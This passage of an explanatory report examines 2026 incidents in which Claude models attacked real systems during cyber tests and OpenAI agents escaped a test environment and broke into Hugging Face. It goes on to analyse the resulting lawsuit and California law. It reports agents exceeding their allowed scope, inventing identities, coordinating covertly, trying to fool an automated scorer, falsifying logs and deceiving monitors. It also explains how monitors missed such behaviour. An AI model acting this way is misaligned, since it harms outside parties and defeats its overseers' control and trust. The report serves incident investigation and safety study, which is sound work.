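On 9 September, Anthropic blamed the models' conduct as well. It identified *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively in ways that justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, in which a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. The company admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own account of them.

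The July post already contained some of the evidence against the July explanation. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then dismissed the possibility that it was on the real internet, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly isolated environment, so the misconfiguration passes the but-for test. Under Ezell and colleagues' scheme, the misconfiguration is a contextual factor, and a tendency that training left in the model is a system factor. The two need different repairs, because closing the network connection prevents a repeat in that test but leaves any fault in the model in place wherever the model is used.

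### What the model wrote

Anthropic used four methods to investigate the models' conduct, starting by reading their chains of thought. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When it saw signs of a real network, it usually described them as realistic details of the simulation, and it took the security companies' scanners for scripted actors. In five places it noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real, though none of those steps was itself harmful.

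Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise real systems by showing separate copies of the model each tool output from the original run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1% of cases, treated it as part of the simulation in 72%, and ignored the question in the other 27%.

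This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. Anthropic asked the copies directly whether each output was real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The original model had also read a prompt stating that it had no internet access, which gave it some reason to interpret a realistic web page as a good imitation. The comparison shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it doesn't by itself show that the model's interpretation in context was unreasonable.

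Anthropic acknowledges that models don't always write down everything that affects their actions, but says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is odd because the investigators had just retracted a conclusion based on the chain of thought.

### Asking the model afterwards

In the second method, researchers cut a transcript off at a chosen point, insert a question from a human, and record the model's answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of answers. That figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero by the time the model published the package, at around action 1,400.

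The prompt's false statement can't easily explain this decline, because signs that the internet was real were accumulating. The decline is therefore better evidence of bias than the 79%. The figures also changed sharply when the software performed a *compaction*, replacing a long history with a summary so that the model could keep working. Acknowledgements fell to almost nothing after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. The model's answer seems to have depended heavily on how the latest summary described the situation.

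Mythos 5's answers also varied with the stated audience, and the share acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read. When the model admitted some risk, researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated, and it stopped or scaled back its plans in only 7%. In one exchange, it first estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 2% or less.

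Opus 4.7, by contrast, confessed when pressed. It said in 89% of answers that its target was a real company, and in 75% that it had permission to be there. When asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. This admission is poor evidence of what guided the model during the attack because, as Breunig pointed out about the sabotage claims, models nearly always apologise when accused. A leading question can produce a confession from one model and a denial from another, and Anthropic found that even small changes in wording affected the answers.

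### Looking inside the model

Interpretability tools are meant to avoid this problem by examining the numbers inside the model instead of its words. Anthropic used two such tools. *Natural language autoencoders* translate the model's internal activity into a paragraph of text. The *template lens* measures how closely that activity resembles the activity that normally comes before a given word.

When Mythos 5 described its environment as simulated, the template lens found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text, although the model had written no such words. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoders produced statements that it was real.

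These results are weak because the first difference is small and Anthropic gives no matched control for the second. The autoencoders can also produce false descriptions. They described the model as rationalising in 4% of the answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, but the model was writing an argument for continuing, so they may simply have described the text. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own, and it found no evidence in the chain of thought that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. It remains unclear whether Mythos 5 deceived its operators or merely reasoned badly.

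### Changing the evidence and running the model again

Anthropic used *resampling* to find out what would have made the model act differently, which the first three methods can't show. It edited the transcript to add or remove a suspected cause, ran the model many times from that point, and had another model grade whether each run still included the harmful step.

In one edit, researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking certificate details, just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan to publish the package. The model then wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but it went ahead in about 45% with or without the edit. Signs that the internet was fake made no clear difference to its actions either. Earlier, when the model was still exploring the network, neither kind of evidence significantly changed its behaviour.

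This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, making it doubt this should have reduced the attacks. By contrast, when researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish instead. The model apparently went ahead if it thought the target might be fake, even without believing that it was.

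Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Reruns in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| Last thing in the transcript | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity influences it more than the instruction does. The experiment supports this, but placing the reminder three turns back creates a transcript in which the model has already ignored it three times. That would seldom happen naturally, because Mythos 5 stops nine times in ten when it has just read the reminder. The 40% figure is therefore a good measure of how hard it is to stop a model that is already disobeying, but it probably doesn't show how long a new instruction stays effective.

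Other limits apply to all the resampling. In the longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies, which may have been unconvincing. The reruns also began partway through the original run, so the model started with a record of earlier bad behaviour. Researchers could not check every grade by hand. They trust differences between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient is likely to be so in both conditions.

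For Opus 4.7, the same method pointed to a different cause. Evidence that the target was a long-established real business barely changed how often the model acted against it (67%, compared with 69% without the evidence). A notice on the target saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without altering anything. A firm note from the operator cut the rate to zero. Clear instructions about scope would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but they would have been less reliable protection against Mythos 5.

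### The model that stopped

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured by the internal research model, the newest of the three models it had looked at, which had recognised that its target was a real company and stopped on its own. Anthropic warned that three isolated cases were not a controlled comparison, but saw a pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately".

In September, Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions. The model backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. The one transcript Anthropic had in July therefore showed an unusual outcome, which a reader could not have known from the transcript alone.

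If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time, so the 5.5% doesn't mean that it would nearly always have continued to the end. But if the reasons that keep it going in one stretch also keep it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

In the reruns, the model never backed off when researchers replaced the real company's name with an invented one, but always did when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. In another test, they told the model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and it quit in every rerun within four turns of finding its target gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command for doing so didn't work. A working way to quit might have prevented the harm for these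 two models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's case

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given the models in its tests internet access, so the false statement about access can't explain what happened there. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of one security challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations.

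Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5, which AISI tested in 43 runs, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI listed several contributing factors. The task was hard, and faulty prompts in some runs led the agent to think it could not succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was watching the runs as they happened. AISI added that the faulty prompts did not fully explain the agent's conduct, since it also misbehaved in runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

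The report also said that AISI could not yet be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Anthropic had made a much stronger claim five days earlier, after only a week of investigation. AISI never had to retract its more cautious statement.

Some of the conduct at AISI was worse than in Anthropic's own four incidents. Anthropic reported in September that Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in those incidents. At AISI, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody confronted it publicly. One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind. Anthropic excluded the AISI case from its September assessment but covered it on 23 October in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According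 to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty".

Alongside that assessment, AISI published its own analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took the summaries that the software writes at a compaction and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let the model continue from each edited summary with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

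After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 reruns. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Preparing an attack counted as continuing, so the reruns did not necessarily all end in a completed attack. Even so, two teams using different transcripts and edits both found that evidence changed what Mythos 5 said much more than what it did.

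Järviniemi and colleagues also compiled 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that a real exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. If Mythos 5 were merely careless, some of its errors should have supported the opposite conclusion. Less capable Claude models made fewer such errors, so lack of ability is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers call the pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to finish the task.

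### Do newer models behave better?

Both teams built simulated tests to measure how common the behaviour was. Anthropic gave models a misconfigured exercise that they could solve only by going outside its stated scope, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or planting malicious code. AISI used 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

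| Model | Anthropic: any severely harmful action | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 is clearly the worst of the four in both columns. For the newer models, the two columns differ by a factor of 30 or more, so these figures depend heavily on the design of the test. AISI counted a narrower kind of act. Anthropic's simulator was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the company warns that its rates are probably too high as a result. The problem extends beyond Claude, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs.

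Two kinds of suspicion complicate the results. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack because it expects no harm, which could make models look more dangerous than they are. Anthropic's test was a simulation, and in every run with severe harm, the model correctly called something in its environment fake. A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may instead behave unusually well, which makes it look safer than it is.

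The second possibility came up in only 2% of AISI's runs of Mythos 5, but much more often in runs of newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues so far can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at recognising a test. In its September assessment, Anthropic credits changes in training for the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic still disagreed about this in October.

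AISI's caution is justified because Anthropic's evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning doesn't show how much of the difference between 60% and 1% is due to training. The results were mixed when Anthropic put newer models into the old transcripts. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than the original models to proceed in each of the three transcripts Anthropic tested. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 in those models' transcripts, but at the point where the research model had begun attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost always attacked them too.

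### Looking for the cause in training

Anthropic next looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. One hypothesis was that reinforcement learning had rewarded it. If so, it should have become more common during training, but a classifier found mild forms in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late.

The behavior closest to the incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and excused it because the website or application was simulated. In one, it used a colleague's credit card without clear permission, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. These episodes were concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a website or application, and some of those tasks had flaws that made the intended solution unavailable. The model was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suspects that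 so much practice in artificial environments may incline models to assume they are in one.

The falling rates are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, but they don't rule out the training as a cause. In OpenAI's goblin case, a habit rewarded in one setting spread to others. A classifier that reads the model's reasoning also can't count biases the model never writes down.

Anthropic identified the removal of a few *alignment environments* from training as a likely contributing factor. These included impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for honestly giving up. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early versions of these environments and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but by no more than training runs normally vary. Anthropic also had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy,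 and employees found the version trained without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version, and now calls removing the environments a mistake.

To test this, Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a broader set of alignment environments. On a scale of 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's score fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released model ended at 4.1. This is good evidence that such training helps, but Anthropic compared only one model of each kind, and the broader set was not the one it had originally left out.

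Scores on the same scale suggest that biased reasoning may not be the full explanation. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored at least as badly as Mythos 5, yet they took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs in Anthropic's simulated exercise, against 82% for Mythos 5. Something else must have made Mythos 5 more dangerous, possibly its greater ability. When Mythos 5 held back in AISI's scenarios, it usually cited a practical obstacle, whereas Opus 5 mainly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope. A more capable model with Mythos 5's habits would meet fewer such obstacles.

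### Repairs and monitoring

Anthropic has added impossible and misconfigured exercises to its pre-release tests, removed or fixed many of the flawed training tasks, and expanded its alignment training. Outside partners must meet new requirements before they can run unreleased models without cyber filters. New monitors are meant to halt a test or training run as soon as a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

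AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. These measures have an advantage over retraining because they work even if nobody finds out why a model attacks.

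Anthropic also checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. The new blocking monitors would have caught them reliably. Claude Code's automatic safety check would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's run looked much like an ordinary exercise.

A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It had accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated, much as Anthropic had in July. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the users' messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor caught the attack only when the model wrote that it had done harm. An investigator should therefore read the actions once without the reasoning and once with it.

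Both organisations have also agreed to outside scrutiny by METR. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information with it. AISI is giving METR its transcripts for an independent review.

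## From incident report to lawsuit: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Two days before Anthropic began searching its transcripts in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a much larger intrusion. During an internal security test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three teams investigated. A nonprofit later sued OpenAI, whose own report contains some of the most useful evidence against it.

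### The warnings before the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must attack a program through one specified weakness. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some from GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the agents shared an internal service that supplied software packages. They learned to leave one another notes there, and the notes grew into a message board. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

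| Date (2026) | What the agents did | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training; some reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | Probed the research network, which set off an alert | Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
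| 5 July | Had taken administrator control of the package service, which then crashed | Responders took the service offline, saved its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Started new security tests | OpenAI had resumed testing after two days of fixes |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion; OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
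| 19 July | Broke into more of OpenAI's own systems, which set off another alert | Responders began stopping the tests |
| 20–21 July | | The companies matched the stolen credentials, and OpenAI disclosed its role |

The responders of 27 June saw that agents were using the package service both to exchange messages and to move around the network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI's fixes on those two days removed one contributing factor, the holes the agents had used, but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. By 8 July agents were on the internet again through another weakness in the same service.

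In a negligence claim, this record bears on foreseeability. By 7 July, people at OpenAI knew that agents were cooperating without permission, that some had reached the internet in May, and that others had taken over a service inside the research network. OpenAI could answer that it closed the holes it knew about, reported the flaw to the software's maker, and could not have known about a weakness nobody had yet found. That is decent evidence of care, but foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact route. By then it was no longer far-fetched that agents might escape from a test and interfere with somebody else's computers. The failure of OpenAI's leaders to understand the significance of the message board would not help the company much, because courts generally treat what employees learn in their jobs as known to the company.

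Even if OpenAI knew that a break-in might happen, it did not connect its agents with the one at Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the agents had lost their access. This matters more in the nonprofit's suit, which requires OpenAI to have acted *knowingly*, than it would in a negligence claim.

### Three inquiries with different evidence

Hugging Face investigated first, without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model. The company had tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own servers, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days.

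Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to its summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), investigators recovered about 17,600 actions, partly from Hugging Face's own logs and partly from logs the agents had left on an outside machine. Hugging Face later corrected what it had said about the length of the campaign, the affected datasets and the role of third parties (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). Such corrections are normal in a fast investigation, and a claimant who quotes an early version may find that it has changed.

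OpenAI had by far the best access, since it held the models, the training records and the alerts. But it did not publish the prompt it had given the agents, and its report has almost none of the code and system evidence that Hugging Face supplied (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

For the outside inquiry, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model.

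| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Its own logs and part of the agents' logs | All internal records, including training runs | About 1,300 transcripts and 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI; talks with nine researchers |
| Dates covered | 9 to 13 July | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the evidence dates from 7 July or later |
| How they read the records | With GLM-5.2 | With techniques OpenAI does not describe, applied to millions of runs | With GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation |
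| Who controlled the text | Hugging Face | OpenAI | The investigators, but OpenAI could remove anything not yet public |
| What they could not establish | What the agents were thinking and, at first, who ran them | Which of several causes the incident needed | How training produced the behaviour, and whether it was part of a pattern |

The accounts disagree about why the agents attacked. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who published on the same day as OpenAI without having seen its report, found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But the agents believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the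 scorer worked so they could fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check.

This second explanation is better supported because it draws on what the agents wrote at the time, which Hugging Face could see only in part. Written reasons can still mislead, as Anthropic learned from its own incidents. The best way to prevent a repeat depends on which explanation is right. If the agents were looking for solutions, OpenAI could hide the solutions better. If they were trying to get round a check they had only read about, it would help more to tell them how the test was scored or to let them report that a task was impossible.

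### When an AI reads the evidence

Three people had six days to review the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, so they used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They report that this sometimes went badly. One AI analyst overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

A subtler problem was that the AI analysts were sympathetic to the agents they were investigating. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious. A second AI analyst, reviewing the write-up, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, because the agent had approval from other agents on the board. Wijk and colleagues saw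 no clear lie, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them on purpose. Another developer's model could have provided a useful check by reading a sample of the same transcripts, if OpenAI had agreed to it.

The records were not fully reliable either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had deliberately falsified entries so that the log showed one command while the computer ran another. The investigators saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries, and all the falsifications they found were small, obvious experiments. Still, a lawyer who offers an agent's log as evidence should expect to be asked whether the agent could have altered it, and should have an independent record, such as Hugging Face's server logs, to compare it with.

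### How independent was the outside inquiry?

About a month before METR published its findings, it described what a serious inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and to have independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, the investigation of the worst ones. Those researchers should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, someone would also remove suspected parts of the training data and measure the effect. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

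OpenAI gave the investigators transcripts and interviews but not the research model or its training data. It had encrypted the model after the incident and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore could not use resampling, which Anthropic had used with Mythos 5. Encrypting the model was a sensible way to contain it, but it also prevented the investigators from using the best method for testing causes. OpenAI kept the weights in restricted storage, so somebody could still run those tests in a properly isolated environment.

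OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or how well OpenAI had responded. Critics called the scope far too narrow, particularly because it excluded the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. Some said an inquiry could not be independent if the company under investigation could edit the result.

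The complaint about scope is right, because the investigators had agreed not to assess what OpenAI knew or whether it acted reasonably, the two things a court or regulator would most want to know. It is harder to show that OpenAI's editing distorted the findings. Wijk and colleagues took no fee, marked the places where OpenAI removed details, and state that it otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also contradicted the company on the agents' motive. When they complained about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and raised the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300.

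They do admit that they knew a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to demand evidence would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

Researchers can also investigate without an invitation. Eight researchers, including Alex Forman and Jeffrey Ladish, studied the traces that the agents had left in public. Their report, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, appeared on 25 September with a dataset that anyone can download. No company could edit the report, but public traces cannot show who at OpenAI saw which alert.

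### Do the repairs fit the causes?

OpenAI attributes the agents' conduct to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, models trained to keep trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. Its best evidence concerns the tasks. Of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, 198 (22%) have never been solved by any model, but these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed there.

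This comparison doesn't separate the effect of an impossible task from the effect of time. An agent with an impossible task tends to keep going longer, and OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were also more likely to join the board. Engineers would have to vary the difficulty and the time limit separately to tell the two effects apart. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded it for probing its surroundings, and that such probing became more common as training went on. As in the goblin case, this suggests that the reward caused the behavior, but OpenAI doesn't report training the model without that reward to check.

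| Cause or failing | Repair | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A shared service gave agents a way out | Stronger isolation, several independent network barriers, and no direct or indirect internet access for high-risk work | Good, and it does not depend on the agents' motives |
| OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly in everyday coding, not in research runs | Automated monitoring of reasoning and actions in training and tests | Good, as long as models write down what they plan to do |
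| Staff saw warnings and let the tests continue | Fixed triggers for raising the alarm; a pause if staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | Good, if staff follow the rule under pressure |
| Training rewarded cheating and unofficial messages | Reward signals against unsafe behaviour, and thresholds for stepping in during training | Plausible, but OpenAI reported no results in August |
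| Some tasks were impossible | ExploitGym switched off | Partial, because the plan has no step for finding impossible tasks in other tests |

OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It made this estimate after studying the incident, so the monitor may do worse on behaviour nobody has seen before. An alert also isn't enough, since OpenAI had one on 27 June, traced it to the right test, and kept the test running. The rule that staff must pause when in doubt addresses that decision, and is probably the most important item on the list after the network barriers.

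In a separate experiment, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software that surround its commercial coding agent. The model's attempts to compromise systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of their earlier rate. This suggests that testing models with this setup is an easy precaution, although the results are preliminary and OpenAI doesn't name the model. However, a test with all the usual restrictions no longer measures what the model could do without them.

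### The nonprofit's suit

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes the claims, which are brought under California's computer crime law, section 502 of the Penal Code. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly and without permission accessed Hugging Face's computers or caused others to do so, took or used data from them, and introduced a "computer contaminant", the law's term for harmful code.

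According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI knew its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. LASST could hardly have made that allegation in detail before August. OpenAI's report describes the alert of 27 June, the advice not to stop and the restart on 7 July, and the count of 700 attacking agents comes from Wijk and colleagues.

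LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST may struggle to show *standing*, the right to bring this claim. Section 502 lets the owner or lessee of a computer or data sue for damage or loss, but the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not LASST's. Groups in this position often turn to California's unfair competition law, which covers unlawful business practices, but a private claimant must have lost money or property because of the practice. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by diverting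 staff time to counter the practice, provided that it wasn't just preparing to sue. LASST would need to show a similar loss from the hack.

The word "knowingly" is the other large obstacle. The published record shows that OpenAI knew its agents were dangerous, but not that it knew at the time that they were inside Hugging Face's computers. LASST could argue that restarting the tests after 5 July amounted to knowingly causing whatever followed. That is a very broad reading of the word, and a judge might well decide that the facts show carelessness instead. Hugging Face would have an easier case, because it owns the computers and could sue for negligence without proving that OpenAI knew about the break-in.

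To get an injunction, LASST must also show that the harm is likely to recur, so OpenAI's repairs will probably become part of the argument. In early October the case was still at the complaint stage, and no court had ruled on any of these points.

Even less had happened publicly on the criminal side. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement by 16 July, before anyone knew that the attacker was OpenAI's, and The Decoder reports that it contacted the FBI. On 3 August Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and compared the case with the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. A difference in intent weakens the comparison. Robert Morris released a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI built its test to keep the agents in. The appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction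 in 1991 held that prosecutors had to prove he intended the access, though not the damage.

### What section 1714.46 takes away

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" to the plaintiff. A company that lost control of an agent therefore cannot use the defense that the agent acted by itself and that nobody at the company did the hacking.

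The same section still lets a defendant offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. If the pharmacy's customer sued in California, the pharmacy could not argue that the chatbot had acted autonomously when it gave its answer about ibuprofen. It could still argue that she would have taken the drug anyway, that nobody could have foreseen the answer, or that her doctor should have warned her.

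OpenAI could likewise argue that the final weakness was unforeseeable, or that users who left Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet share the blame. The argument about cause looks less promising, because OpenAI has admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and its claim about the new monitoring implies that a working alarm might have prevented the break-in.

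Section 1714.46 removes a defence without creating a new kind of liability, so LASST would still have to prove every part of its underlying claim, including OpenAI's knowledge. The section concerns who caused the harm, and nothing in its wording attributes an agent's awareness to the company. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as outside their task, so LASST might argue that OpenAI would be restating the forbidden defence if it denied knowing what its agents knew. But OpenAI would be pointing to a gap in LASST's proof, which a defendant can always do. The section also refers to harm "to the plaintiff", so LASST may not be able to use it unless it can show that it was harmed itself.

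### Does an honest report cost too much?

If OpenAI's admissions help LASST, other companies may conclude that they should publish less. How sound that conclusion is depends partly on what they could keep secret by not publishing.

US law protects confidential communications with lawyers for the purpose of legal advice (*attorney-client privilege*) and most material prepared for litigation (the *work product* doctrine). Companies therefore often have their lawyers hire the technical investigators. OpenAI says that outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were "retained to assist counsel". This may protect drafts and the experts' advice, but not the facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company can withhold what an employee told its lawyers but not the underlying facts. A claimant could therefore demand the alert of 27 June and question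 the staff who handled it, even if OpenAI had published nothing about the incident.

Hiring investigators through lawyers doesn't always keep their report confidential either. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over an outside security firm's report on a data breach at the bank, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A company also can't claim its conclusions are confidential once it has published them.

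The rules on later repairs are more favorable to defendants. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars claimants from using precautions taken after an event to prove negligence or culpable conduct, and Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is similar. Without such rules, a company might leave a danger in place for fear that fixing it would count as an admission of fault. LASST therefore cannot try to prove that OpenAI was at fault in July by pointing out that it tightened its network afterwards.

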